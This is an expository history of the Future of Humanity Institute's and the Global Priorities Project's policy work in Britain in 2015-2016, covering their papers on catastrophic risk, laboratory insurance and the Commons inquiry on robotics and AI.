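# The Future of Humanity Institute's policy work in Britain, 2015 to 2016

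## The institute, its policy partner and its contacts in government

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers to them. Its central concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. The technology writer James Martin provided its first funding through the interdisciplinary Oxford school named after him. It belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers included mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. At the end of 2016 it had about 24 people, including research associates and support staff, according to its *Annual Review 2016*. In 2015 and 2016 a few of them tried to interest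 British ministers, officials and MPs in catastrophic risks, often through a small joint venture, the Global Priorities Project.

### Why a philosophy group turned to policy

In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as improving memory or attention. Sandberg, one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, wrote in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and that its chapter on artificial intelligence outgrew the rest. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). In it, Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. A system far more capable than people might therefore pursue goals that harm them, and its makers would need a reliable way to control it.

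This engineering problem becomes a problem for governments once several developers compete, because a developer who spends time on safety may lose the race to one who does not. A safe design also protects nobody if the leading developer does not use it. Sandberg wrote that FHI's members increasingly saw the safe development and deployment of AI as a set of problems separate from the technical one. The book's success also brought in funding. In 2015 FHI researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a body founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, and Bostrom won €2 million from the European Research Council.

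*Superintelligence* only partly explains FHI's policy work, which was under way before the book came out. The Oxford Martin School had long pressed its institutes to show how their research could change anything outside the university. In 2014 seven researchers, including Bostrom, wrote a policy briefing on "unprecedented technological risks". Two of them, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, then contributed a chapter on existential risk to that year's annual report by the government's chief scientific adviser. *Superintelligence* probably brought a bigger audience and a bigger budget to work FHI's staff were already doing.

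### The Global Priorities Project

The project began in January 2014 as a pilot inside the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and effort do the most good; Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill did much to start it. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt did most of the project's work in its first year, spending three-quarters of his time on it. Seb Farquhar joined from the consultancy McKinsey in January 2015 to do research and manage the project, but six months later he became the Centre's executive director and halved his hours on the project.

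In the summer of 2014 the Global Priorities Project's aims were still loosely defined. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity that was also part of the Centre, reported in *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (2014) that the project was aiming at both policymakers and philanthropists. The project had some access to "moderately senior" people in government and the civil service, and was testing how hard it would be to push policies through. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt later described the job, in *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*, as researching priorities and connecting effective altruists to governments and foundations.

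The project estimated that it had used about 34 months of full-time work between its start and the autumn of 2015, including eight months by summer interns, and that a little over a third of its effort had gone into policy, or roughly one person's work for a year. Donors covered much of the cost, and the budget for 2016 was £217,000. The Future of Life Institute paid for a study of priorities within AI safety, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for a report on existential risk and governance.

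FHI and the Centre shared the project mainly through people who worked with both. Cotton-Barratt worked for both organisations. Niel Bowerman, who had put a little time into the project from the start, was also affiliated with both, and Ord was an FHI researcher who took part in the Centre's policy meetings. As a result, the same piece of work could appear under two or three names. When Cotton-Barratt gave evidence to MPs in 2016, FHI credited the evidence to an FHI researcher and the accompanying document to the joint project.

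Until 2016 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran as a federation of five largely autonomous teams. In July of that year the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) announced that it had given up this arrangement, and the project lost its independence. The Centre's *CEA update, August 2016* (2016) places Cotton-Barratt in a new research team, dividing his time with FHI, while Farquhar and a colleague were asking outside advisers whether the Centre should go into policy more aggressively. FHI took on the project's policy work, and in its update for the first three months of 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that this side of the project "has now joined FHI". Farquhar also moved to FHI, and the Centre's short staff biography, *Seb Farquhar*, gives his later post as a project manager there, responsible for external relations.

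### How an outside expert reaches the British state

Outsiders can put their views to government publicly or privately. The public route is through select committees, cross-party groups of MPs that each examine a subject or a department. A committee opens an inquiry by publishing its questions and calling for written evidence, which anyone may send. It then invites some people to give oral evidence by answering members' questions at a public hearing, and publishes a transcript. The members agree on a report with recommendations. The government must publish a formal response, normally within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. House of Lords committees work in much the same way.

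This route requires little work from a small research group, but the committee has to pick the right subject first. In 2014 Ord, Cotton-Barratt and others around the Centre considered trying to get a science and technology committee, in either House, to open an inquiry into unprecedented technological risks. They gave up the idea because committees do no original research and mostly compile what witnesses tell them, and too little work had been done on remedies for existential risk for witnesses to agree on any. The plan also needed a sympathetic member with plenty of spare time. Two years later the Commons committee chose to examine robotics and artificial intelligence, and Cotton-Barratt was one of the witnesses.

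Academics can advise government privately through a memo, a meeting or a seminar. This does not require an inquiry, so an academic with one good contact can do it at any time. Such exchanges leave little public record. Departments publish brief lists of ministers' outside meetings, but most civil servants can meet an academic without any published record, and the academic may never learn whether the conversation had any effect.

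In about a year up to 2014, the Centre's staff had more than a dozen meetings with politicians, party advisers and civil servants, and drew up hundreds of policy options. Few of the options led to anything. Some would have cost the government money, some would have lost it votes, and others, such as shelters against a global catastrophe, sounded too strange to defend in public. Officials were willing to listen, and the 2014 briefing on technological risks circulated in several departments, but the staff found it harder to come up with practical requests than to get a hearing.

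### The contacts of 2015

FHI's dealings with government in 2015 are thinly documented. Timelines Wiki found no annual report from FHI for 2011 to 2015, and it left policy advice out of its chronology because there were many such events and it was unclear which mattered.

The clearest case from that year was a technical one, involving the British government's national assessment of possible emergencies, which scores each for likelihood and impact. Staff of the Global Priorities Project thought that part of the method for scoring impact was poorly founded. They sent the responsible team a short paper, met its members, and followed up with a second paper. The team was then finishing a review of its methods, and the project's staff understood that it had made some changes in the direction they had recommended. They believed they were a good share of the people asking for those changes, but acknowledged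 that others had asked for at least some of them. They hoped a sounder method might change how the government ranked risks and, in turn, how it allocated research money.

All of this is self-reported, but the claim is more specific than most in the later record. It identifies a particular fault in a particular document, includes a meeting with the officials responsible for that document, and gives a modest account of who deserved the credit.

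The project made a second, far bigger claim early in 2016. In an appeal for donations, it listed among its "tangible results" a decision by the Department for International Development, then the ministry in charge of overseas aid, to put £2.5 billion into research on the diseases that cause the most suffering. One of the Centre's defenders, discussing its value for money, acknowledged that it might be responsible for only a very small part of this. That caution seems right, because a large ministry with its own economists and scientific advisers had many reasons to spend more on medical research, and the project could give the matter at most a few months of one person's time.

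Bostrom also spoke that autumn at an event on the policy implications of AI, held by the think tank Policy Exchange and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a sister institute founded at Cambridge University in 2012. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Exchange* (2015) reproduces the views of two other speakers. Michael Osborne, an Oxford machine-learning researcher, warned that automation put 35% of British jobs at high risk. Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, told readers not to panic, but argued that a superintelligent machine would not share human goals by default and that research on the problem should start early. Because the think tank is not part of the government, the event was more an example of FHI's public advocacy than of its contacts with the state.

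### The contacts of 2016

The annual review for 2016 lists four British public bodies that FHI met: Parliament, the Prime Minister's office, the Department for International Development and the Bank of England. It seldom records what anyone said or what changed afterwards.

The Future of Humanity Institute listed the Prime Minister's office among the bodies with which it had "engaged in consultations", in the same sentence as the Finnish foreign ministry and several American defence and intelligence agencies. It gave no date, names or subject, so the entry could refer to a series of briefings or a single phone call. Theresa May replaced David Cameron as prime minister in July 2016, and the entry doesn't show whose office the institute consulted.

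Ord had been meeting senior decision-makers at the aid ministry to help them use ideas from effective altruism when setting priorities. The review gives no dates or names for these meetings, and some may have taken place before 2016. Ord's published work suggests what he is likely to have told them. In a 2013 paper he had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who fails to compare them can easily lose 99% of the good the money could have done. This argument is about aid and has no direct bearing on extinction or AI.

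Bostrom gave a seminar to staff at the Bank of England on 11 April 2016, the only one of these private contacts with both an exact date and a known subject. In its summer update, the Future of Humanity Institute (2016) gave the topic as macrostrategy, its term for the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term future. Bostrom discussed the considerations that could overturn a choice of action for an altruist who cares about future people as much as present ones.

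The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the 2021 national assessment of university research, claims that FHI researchers had "worked closely" with several institutions, including the Bank, and that those institutions' emerging policies on ethical AI had benefited. Its only evidence for the Bank is this seminar, which was about how an altruist should weigh the far future and is therefore weak support for a claim about the Bank's AI policy.

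FHI described only one contact with Parliament in any detail, Cotton-Barratt's evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee. It also reported "consultations" with Parliament but did not say who took part. Sandberg later named eight FHI staff, including Bostrom, Ord and Osborne, whom Parliament had invited to present over the institute's lifetime, but he gave no dates. According to Oxford's case study, Bostrom testified to a Lords committee on AI in October 2017. For most of the others, Sandberg's list does not show whether they spoke in 2015 or 2016, or to whom. Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in 2016, when Britain was still in the European Union.

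The best-documented meeting of the two years took place in Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016. Its main government client was foreign. The Global Priorities Project brought together twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden to discuss how governments might deal with existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute's published account lists the participants' countries but not their names, so it is unclear whether any British official attended. Researchers from the institute and the project had set most of the long-term aims beforehand, and the guests' task was to think of concrete objectives achievable within five to ten years.

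The guests produced more than 140 ideas, and the lists from different groups overlapped so little that the organisers suspected there were many more to find. The guests then ranked the ideas, in one session for impact and in another for tractability. The top three were a series of side-events on existential risk at gatherings such as the Davos forum, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for an engineered pandemic. Many of the other high-ranking ideas would have funded more research or raised awareness. Direct measures, such as persuading a large country to hold six months' stocks of food and fertiliser, often ranked lower. FHI suggested that the field might be at too early a stage for direct measures, or that the ranking reflected the guests' expertise.

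Afterwards, researchers from FHI and the Centre travelled to Helsinki, where they discussed existential risk with several government agencies and attended meetings at the office of the Finnish president. The project's report for the Finnish foreign ministry followed in January 2017. It made three recommendations, only one of which, pandemic planning, had been among the workshop's top three.

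## The joint papers on catastrophic risk

Between 2014 and 2017, researchers from FHI and the Global Priorities Project presented their arguments about catastrophic risk to governments in a series of papers. They wrote little of this work specifically for the British government. One paper addressed an American dispute about virus research, another went to Finland's foreign ministry, and the rest were for governments in general.

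### The 2014 brief on new technologies

The series began with the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), the brief that had circulated in several British departments. Its seven authors picked out four technologies. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of biological systems, could let a terrorist group build a disease worse than any that evolution produces. A single country could use geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, without understanding its side effects. Home manufacturing, of which 3D printing is an early form, could put weapons beyond government control. Advanced AI could give one country a decisive advantage over all others, or cause an accident by carrying out a task in a way its makers had not foreseen.

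The brief's main argument is economic. Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who did not pay. A country that pays for it gets back only a small part of the value, so markets and individual governments provide too little. Cooperation could fix this, but governments would first have to agree on how much an unprecedented disaster matters. Politics makes the shortfall worse. The costs of regulation fall on a few industries, which lobby against it, while the benefits are spread thinly and hard to see when safety measures work. Many of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot vote, and politicians facing an election every few years have little reason to act for them.

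This explains why protection might be too low, but not by how much. To gauge that, the brief offered a rough calculation. It took world output of $70 trillion a year, assumed no growth, and discounted future output at 3% a year, which makes all future output worth more than $2,000 trillion today. A catastrophe that destroyed a tenth of that would cause a loss of about $200 trillion. A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century is roughly 0.1% a year, and 0.1% of $200 trillion is $200 billion a year. The 10% is the weak point, because it came from a survey of people at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, who were probably more worried about the subject than most experts. The $200 billion is also the value of removing the whole risk, which none of the brief's proposals could do.

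The authors thought it was too early for measures against particular disasters, so they first proposed ways to improve knowledge and institutions. Governments could pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, add technological risks to their risk registers, and commission an independent review like the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. They could also make institutions accountable to future generations, promote a safety culture like the nuclear industry's, give scientists an anonymous way to report worries, and require laboratories in dangerous fields to insure against catastrophic accidents.

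Most of the nine longer-term proposals concerned disease. They included a government body to oversee public funding of the riskiest research, a register of researchers in dangerous fields, screening of orders and customers by DNA-synthesis companies, early-warning systems at ports, broad-spectrum vaccines and drugs, and emergency plans for a country whose leaders have fallen ill. Poorer countries would get safe technology in return for setting up monitoring, and prediction markets would give earlier warning of new threats. The only proposal specific to AI was a subsidy for safe virtual environments for developing and testing it.

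The proposal on risk registers most resembles the project's work with British officials in 2015, though that work was about how to score risks rather than about new technologies.

### Making laboratories pay for the risk of a pandemic

The insurance proposal took up one bullet point in 2014. Events in the United States prompted three researchers to expand it into a working paper two years later. In October 2014 the American government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research of concern, which may make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, then commissioned a study of the risks and benefits from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The consultants put tentative numbers on the risk of laboratory accidents, but they could describe the benefits and the risk of deliberate misuse only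 in words, so nobody could calculate whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed that funders put a price on a project's risk, add it to the project's cost, and leave scientists to judge whether the likely discoveries justified the total. At present the harm from an escaped virus is an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide on the experiment. A risky project can therefore win a grant over a safer one of almost equal promise.

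Compulsory insurance would move that cost to the laboratory in five steps:

1. The legislature classes the experiments as an inherently dangerous activity. The laboratory then has strict liability, meaning that it must pay for damage from an accident even if nobody was careless.
2. The laboratory must buy insurance as a condition of its grant. Liability alone would not be enough, because a university cannot pay out more than it owns and so has little financial reason to worry about larger losses.
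3. An insurer estimates the probability and cost of an accident and sets a premium to cover the expected damage.
4. The premium becomes part of the grant application, and reviewers compare the full price with that of other projects.
5. A laboratory that finds a safer way to run the experiment pays a lower premium.

The authors also wanted governments to raise research budgets to match, so that science as a whole would not shrink.

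They gave no sample premium, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose a year of experiments costs $1 million and carries a one-in-a-million chance of starting a pandemic that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 trillion divided by a million, or $5 million. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would equal that amount and raise the project's total cost to $6 million. Reviewers should then fund it only if they expect more from it than from six ordinary $1 million projects combined. If the laboratory switched to a weakened strain and cut the probability to one in a hundred million, the premium would fall to $50,000.

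Insurers might refuse to sell this cover, because a bad pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people and bankrupt even the largest insurer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answered that the law could cap liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry, since the state or the public would bear any larger loss anyway. They argued that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. That is plausible, but the cap gives up much of the original aim. In the example above, a cap of $100 billion would cut the premium from $5 million to $100,000, and the public would again bear 98% of the expected cost.

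Scientists also disagree about how likely accidents are, and if one expert's estimate is a hundred times another's, so is the resulting premium. The Cambridge researcher Simon Beard, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, noted that the group Scientists for Science, which opposed the pause, thought the risks and benefits hard to assess accurately. The working paper answered that insurers already model terrorism and pandemics, that governments could subsidise better models, and that an insurer loses money if it gets the risk wrong. The last point is weaker than it looks, because an insurer could underprice a one-in-a-million risk for decades before any loss exposed the mistake.

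Insurance also does little about deliberate misuse. If someone used published results to make a weapon, it would be hard to trace the disaster back to a particular grant, and Gryphon had concluded that such risks looked at least as large as those from accidents. The paper therefore offered an alternative in which a state-commissioned body would estimate the expected damage in money and the laboratory would pay that sum to a public authority. This needs neither a willing insurer nor a traceable culprit, but the assessors would have no money at stake and might bend to political pressure. The paper did not choose between the two schemes, and it recommended starting only with the research under the American pause. A journal version, *Pricing externalities to balance public risks and benefits of research*, appeared in 2017.

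In July 2016 Cotton-Barratt, Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Nicholas Evans of the University of Pennsylvania published a related paper, *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, in the journal *Risk Analysis*. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they argued that society may spend too little on protecting people from large, unlikely catastrophes compared with smaller, more frequent accidents.

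### Global Catastrophic Risks 2016

The most widely reported paper in the series, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), appeared in April 2016 and surveyed the main threats and what governments could do about them. Four of the five authors, including John Halstead and Stefan Schubert, belonged to the Global Priorities Project, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie belonged to FHI. They wrote it for the Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012. FHI's Stuart Armstrong had already co-written a report for the same foundation, *12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). The foundation has continued its series of reports, most recently with *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* (2026).

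The 2016 report defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that might kill a tenth of the world's population. Humanity could recover from such an event, so the threshold is much lower than for existential risk, but it is still high by historical standards. In a HuffPost article on the day the report came out, Farquhar wrote that the 1918 influenza killed as many as one person in twenty, which is below the threshold. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may each have killed nearly one in six.

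The authors separated dangers that could strike at any time from those likely to grow as technology develops. Gizmodo reported that they ranked nuclear war and pandemics, natural or engineered, as the most likely, ahead of extreme climate change, geoengineering and AI. The report was fairly cautious about AI, considering that it had an FHI author and appeared two years after *Superintelligence*. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted a passage saying that AI could cause "massive disruption" but only "in the longer run". Farquhar's article gives the main recommendations for each risk.

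| Risk | Position in the ranking | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Among the likeliest | Continue non-proliferation and reduce stockpiles |
| Natural and engineered pandemics | Among the likeliest | Plan for exceptionally severe outbreaks, through the World Health Organization and national governments |
| Extreme climate change | Below war and pandemics | Cut emissions faster; rich countries could ban new coal plants that do not capture their carbon |
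| Geoengineering and AI | Below war and pandemics | Work with researchers and prepare regulation that can adapt |
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Low probability | Study how to survive and recover, for example with alternative foods |

Farquhar presented these recommendations as advice to "the world's governments". A British minister could have acted on some of them, but most needed agreement between countries.

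### The car-crash comparison

Journalists were most interested in a different part of the report, a full-page pull quote. According to the quote, the Stern Review had "suggested a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year", which, if right, would make a typical person over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

The arithmetic is correct. If humanity has a 99.9% chance of surviving each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, an article for *Fortune*, gave an American's risk of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. Geier converted the lifetime figure to 1.2%, but 1 in 120 is 0.83%. On the annual figures, extinction is more than nine times as likely as a fatal crash. BioEdge put the crash risk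 at "below 2%", which would lower the ratio to about five.

The problem is the 0.1% figure, which comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's discount rate. Economists discount future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. *Debating Climate Economics*, a survey of the dispute over Stern's methods, explains that at a rate of 3%, £103 a year from now is worth £100 today. Stern preferred a much lower rate, 1.4%. Most of that allowed for economic growth, since an extra pound matters less to someone richer. The remaining 0.1% allowed for the possibility that future people would not exist at all. Stern needed a small number there to avoid treating future people as less important merely because they come later, and he chose 0.1%. It was a discounting assumption, not an estimate based on any study of wars, diseases or asteroids.

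A critic on Tumblr soon pointed this out. *The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016) quotes the critic's verdict that FHI "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". FHI took the blame for a report that came mostly from its partner, which is one risk of publishing jointly.

The Global Priorities Project quickly posted an erratum that accepted the basic criticism and linked to it. The project also got *The Atlantic*, which had built an article around the comparison, to correct its text, but the magazine's correction misstated the number as ".01", ten times too high. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman described the episode in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016).

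Sandman thought that the authors had done as much as anyone could reasonably ask, and that their main point still held, which was that people take precautions against car crashes and so should also take some against rarer and larger disasters. This is partly fair, and the authors did admit elsewhere in the report that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction reliably. But without the 0.1% figure, the comparison had no evidence behind it. Farquhar had been more careful in his own article, where he said that the result followed if the review was "right to use" the figure. Even this wording gave a modelling assumption the authority of a British government review.

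### The report for Finland and a critique from inside the field

The last paper in the series, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), was written for Finland's foreign ministry and grew out of the February 2016 workshop and the Helsinki meetings. It made three recommendations, which the authors chose from more than 100 proposals with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. Halstead, one of the authors, told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the aim was to suggest things diplomats could do.

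Its first recommendation was to agree international rules for research into solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The technique might limit the damage from climate change, but stopping it suddenly would make temperatures rise very fast. One country could also start using it without the others' consent. The paper argued that the lack of agreed rules might be holding back safe research. Its second recommendation was for countries to plan and rehearse together for an engineered pandemic, because existing exercises mostly assumed modest outbreaks within one country. The third, to build international support for reducing existential risk, was much vaguer, with options ranging from declarations and training courses to a new United Nations office.

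The report treated probability more carefully than its predecessor. It gave no figure for the risk of extinction from nuclear war, and warned that existing estimates were very uncertain. Its assessment of natural pandemics used evidence from other species. Biologists attributed only 31 of the 833 recorded plant and animal extinctions since 1500 to infectious disease. The authors concluded from this, and from the size and spread of the human population, that a natural pandemic was very unlikely to kill everyone. They were more worried about an engineered pandemic, because the pathogen's designers might combine traits that natural selection tends to keep apart.

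Two insiders, Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of its Cambridge sister institute, later attacked the intellectual basis of this kind of advice. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that the most influential work on existential risk rested on a "techno-utopian approach". Its followers, they wrote, want humanity to develop technology as far as it can, count the well-being of all possible future people equally, and often put the far future ahead of people alive today. Under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Few people outside the field would call it one, so an official who accepts the definition may also be accepting contested values.

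Cremer and Kemp also objected to "arbitrary categorisations of risk" and to the field's neglect of established methods of risk assessment. One alternative they cited covers a society's vulnerability and exposure as well as the hazard itself. They feared that talk of extinction could help governments justify dangerous emergency measures. They wanted researchers to separate the study of catastrophes from the ethics of the far future, recruit from a wider range of people, and let the public deliberate over policy.

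Cremer and Kemp were criticising the field as a whole, and they acknowledged that individual authors held its assumptions to different degrees. The 2016 report is less open to their criticism about values, since anyone can object to the death of a tenth of humanity without holding a view about the far future. Much of the 2014 brief's case also rested on present lives and ordinary economic losses. The 2017 report is more open to the criticism, because it adopted Bostrom's definition almost word for word. It does discuss vulnerability, noting that one disaster could leave a society less able to withstand the next. But a few dozen researchers and policymakers helped choose its recommendations, and Cremer and Kemp wanted a much wider public to have a say.

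## The evidence to the Commons inquiry on robotics and AI

In the spring of 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee invited evidence on robotics and artificial intelligence, which allowed FHI and its partners to put their case on the parliamentary record. UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016) dates the inquiry from 22 March. The committee explained in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that it chose the subject after asking the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, which the government could not produce.

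The committee asked for views on four matters. Three were mainly economic: how robots and AI would change jobs and skills, whether Britain was making use of the opportunities, and whether its research funding would keep it at the forefront. The fourth was the social, legal and ethical issues and how to address them. The list did not mention catastrophe or human-level AI (AI that matches people in almost all domains), so anyone worried about either had to raise it under the fourth heading. The committee received 67 written submissions and heard 12 witnesses.

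### The written submissions

Three of the submissions came from FHI and its associates. The Global Priorities Project submitted one alone (ROB0051) and another jointly with FHI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute (ROB0052). Cotton-Barratt submitted supplementary evidence under his own name (ROB0074).

The committee used an example from the project's submission of a machine whose decisions people could not explain. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In one game it played a move so odd that the commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. The program could not produce an explanation for the move, and its makers could not fully reconstruct one. The committee thought the lack of an explanation was harmless in a board game but much less so in medicine or finance.

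The joint submission made the most concrete proposal. Its four organisations argued that a "Warnock-Style" commission would be the best way for Britain to apply its expertise in AI's implications. Future Advocacy, which also sent evidence, made the same suggestion.

The model was the inquiry into the ethics of IVF that the philosopher Mary Warnock chaired in the early 1980s. The government-appointed panel, which included people from outside medicine, took evidence and reported in 1984. It recommended a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and a ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put both into law in 1990, so a temporary inquiry led to a permanent regulator and an easily understood limit.

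The Warnock panel is an attractive precedent for a new technology that frightens people, but it suits the AI of 2016, such as software for diagnosing patients or driving cars, better than human-level AI. IVF already worked when Warnock began, so the panel could find out what doctors did and decide which practices to allow. A panel on human-level AI in 2016 would have had nothing to inspect, and could not have known what to measure to set a limit like Warnock's 14 days for embryo research.

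The philosopher Huw Price made a different request in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*. He had co-founded the Cambridge centre that signed the joint submission, but wrote this one in a personal capacity. He dealt only with the long term, and began with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In 1965 Good tried to estimate the value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". He took a figure of £100 billion for the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the effect might be enormously bad instead of enormously good.

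Price thought that only the incentives had changed much in fifty years. Each step towards more capable AI would now be very valuable to companies and to national security, so the work would continue whether or not anyone had planned for its results. The timing was hard to predict because progress might depend on an unknown number of new ideas.

He argued that a single decisive intervention was impractical because the technology might arrive at any time over many decades and would keep changing until then. He therefore asked the committee to propose a permanent body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI, advise on it, and keep technologists, academics and policymakers working together. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term, since urgent matters would otherwise always take priority over distant ones.

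Price's reasoning counts against a commission modelled strictly on Warnock's, which would report once and dissolve. Such an inquiry can settle a question about an existing technique, but its advice on AI might be out of date within a few years. But the body Price himself proposed might have struggled to keep ministers' attention, because in 2016 they needed advice on driverless cars and patient records, and it could not help with either.

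The submissions were also less independent of one another than their number might suggest. Price coordinated his with one from Simon Beard at the Cambridge centre, and was about to direct a new Cambridge institute on the future of intelligence, which had partners in Oxford. He and the joint submission's signatories agreed on the problem but hadn't settled on a single institution for MPs to recommend.

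### How far off was human-level AI?

The committee held its first hearing on 24 May 2016. The transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), contains 82 numbered questions. Four scientists and engineers answered the first 53. Cotton-Barratt, appearing as an FHI research fellow, answered the rest with Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns against weapons that cause unacceptable harm. The transcript lists the joint submission among the witnesses' written evidence.

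Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP chairing the session, opened by asking about the state of AI. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, distinguished AI for narrow tasks, which was already in every smartphone, from general AI, which was "an extremely long way away". He expected tools to become gradually smarter and more general. At Q20 the Labour MP Graham Stringer apologised for asking about *The Terminator*, the film in which a weapons system turns on humanity. Jennings replied that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because nobody knew how to get there from the current state of the art. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that science fiction distracted people from jobs and growth.

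Blackwood opened the second panel's questioning at Q54. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was extremely hard to be confident about the answer, then reported surveys of people who worked on AI. The average expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving within the 2020s. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that people who choose to work in a field may be optimistic about it, but said they knew the technology better than outsiders did.

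The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The surveys' even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 were for a date 24 to 34 years away, which many people would call a long way off. Jennings's remark about lifetimes is harder to reconcile with the surveys, since an MP aged 40 at the hearing would be between 64 and 74 by then. But he was answering a question about machines escaping human control, and human-level AI could arrive without that happening.

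Neither witness offered much evidence. Jennings gave his own judgement and a reason for it. Cotton-Barratt reported the views of many experts, some of whom were presumably as sceptical as Jennings, but he did not name the surveys he was drawing on, and a survey of opinion cannot show that the people surveyed are any good at predicting inventions. Price's submission cites a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, FHI's director. The MPs might have wanted to know that Bostrom had helped to produce some of the best-known figures on the subject, though his involvement doesn't make them wrong.

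In her next question Blackwood left out the caveats and restated the estimate as fact, saying that the potential for general AI in the 2020s "is 10%". She put this to Moyes, who said he had no idea.

A decade later, Jennings's picture of AI as software for very narrow tasks is out of date, because one general-purpose model can write programs, translate and explain chemistry to a student. The 2020s have three years left, so nobody can yet say whether human-level AI will arrive before they end, but the 10% estimate looks much less fanciful than it must have seemed to some people in the room.

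At Q56, Cotton-Barratt said that a technology able to transform society deserved attention even if it was decades off. He said the outcome could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, a phrase he attributed to Stephen Hawking, or somewhere in between. He also told the committee that Britain led the world in studying these questions, and that he knew of no academic centres elsewhere doing so. Price had written something similar. Both men worked for the centres they were praising, and Cotton-Barratt's not knowing of others is weak evidence that Britain led the world.

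### Rules for more capable machines

At Q57, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked Cotton-Barratt what legislators should be doing now. He said it was too early for MPs to try to write definitive answers to the long-term questions, but that they should consider how each new rule would work if AI improved radically. A rule that works for today's systems may be a bad one for much more powerful systems, and countries tend to keep arrangements once they are in place. Good early rules might also serve as an example to other countries.

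This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but an official drafting a rule would want an example of a rule that fails the test, and Cotton-Barratt gave none. Two of his later answers come closest to showing what a durable rule might look like.

At Q62 the Conservative MP Tania Mathias asked whether autonomous weapons might have benefits, such as fewer deaths from friendly fire. Moyes agreed that computers and sensors could make attacks more accurate, provided that a person chose the target. Cotton-Barratt said that letting machines decide to take lives might be "a natural bright line", and that a country should think carefully before crossing it for a short-term gain. He ended by saying that the issue was complicated and that he was not sure.

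Such a line is attractive because it would stay in the same place however good the machines became. Moyes had already shown the committee why it might be hard to draw. At Q58 he described a weapon that strikes one object a person has chosen, one that strikes any object of a certain type within a small area, and one that searches a wide area for a long time with a broad list of targets. A person has some control in all three cases, but in the last the commander cannot predict where the force will fall. The British government said that its weapons would always be under human control, which could describe any of the three. Article 36 wanted to add the word "meaningful" so that countries would have to argue about how much control was enough.

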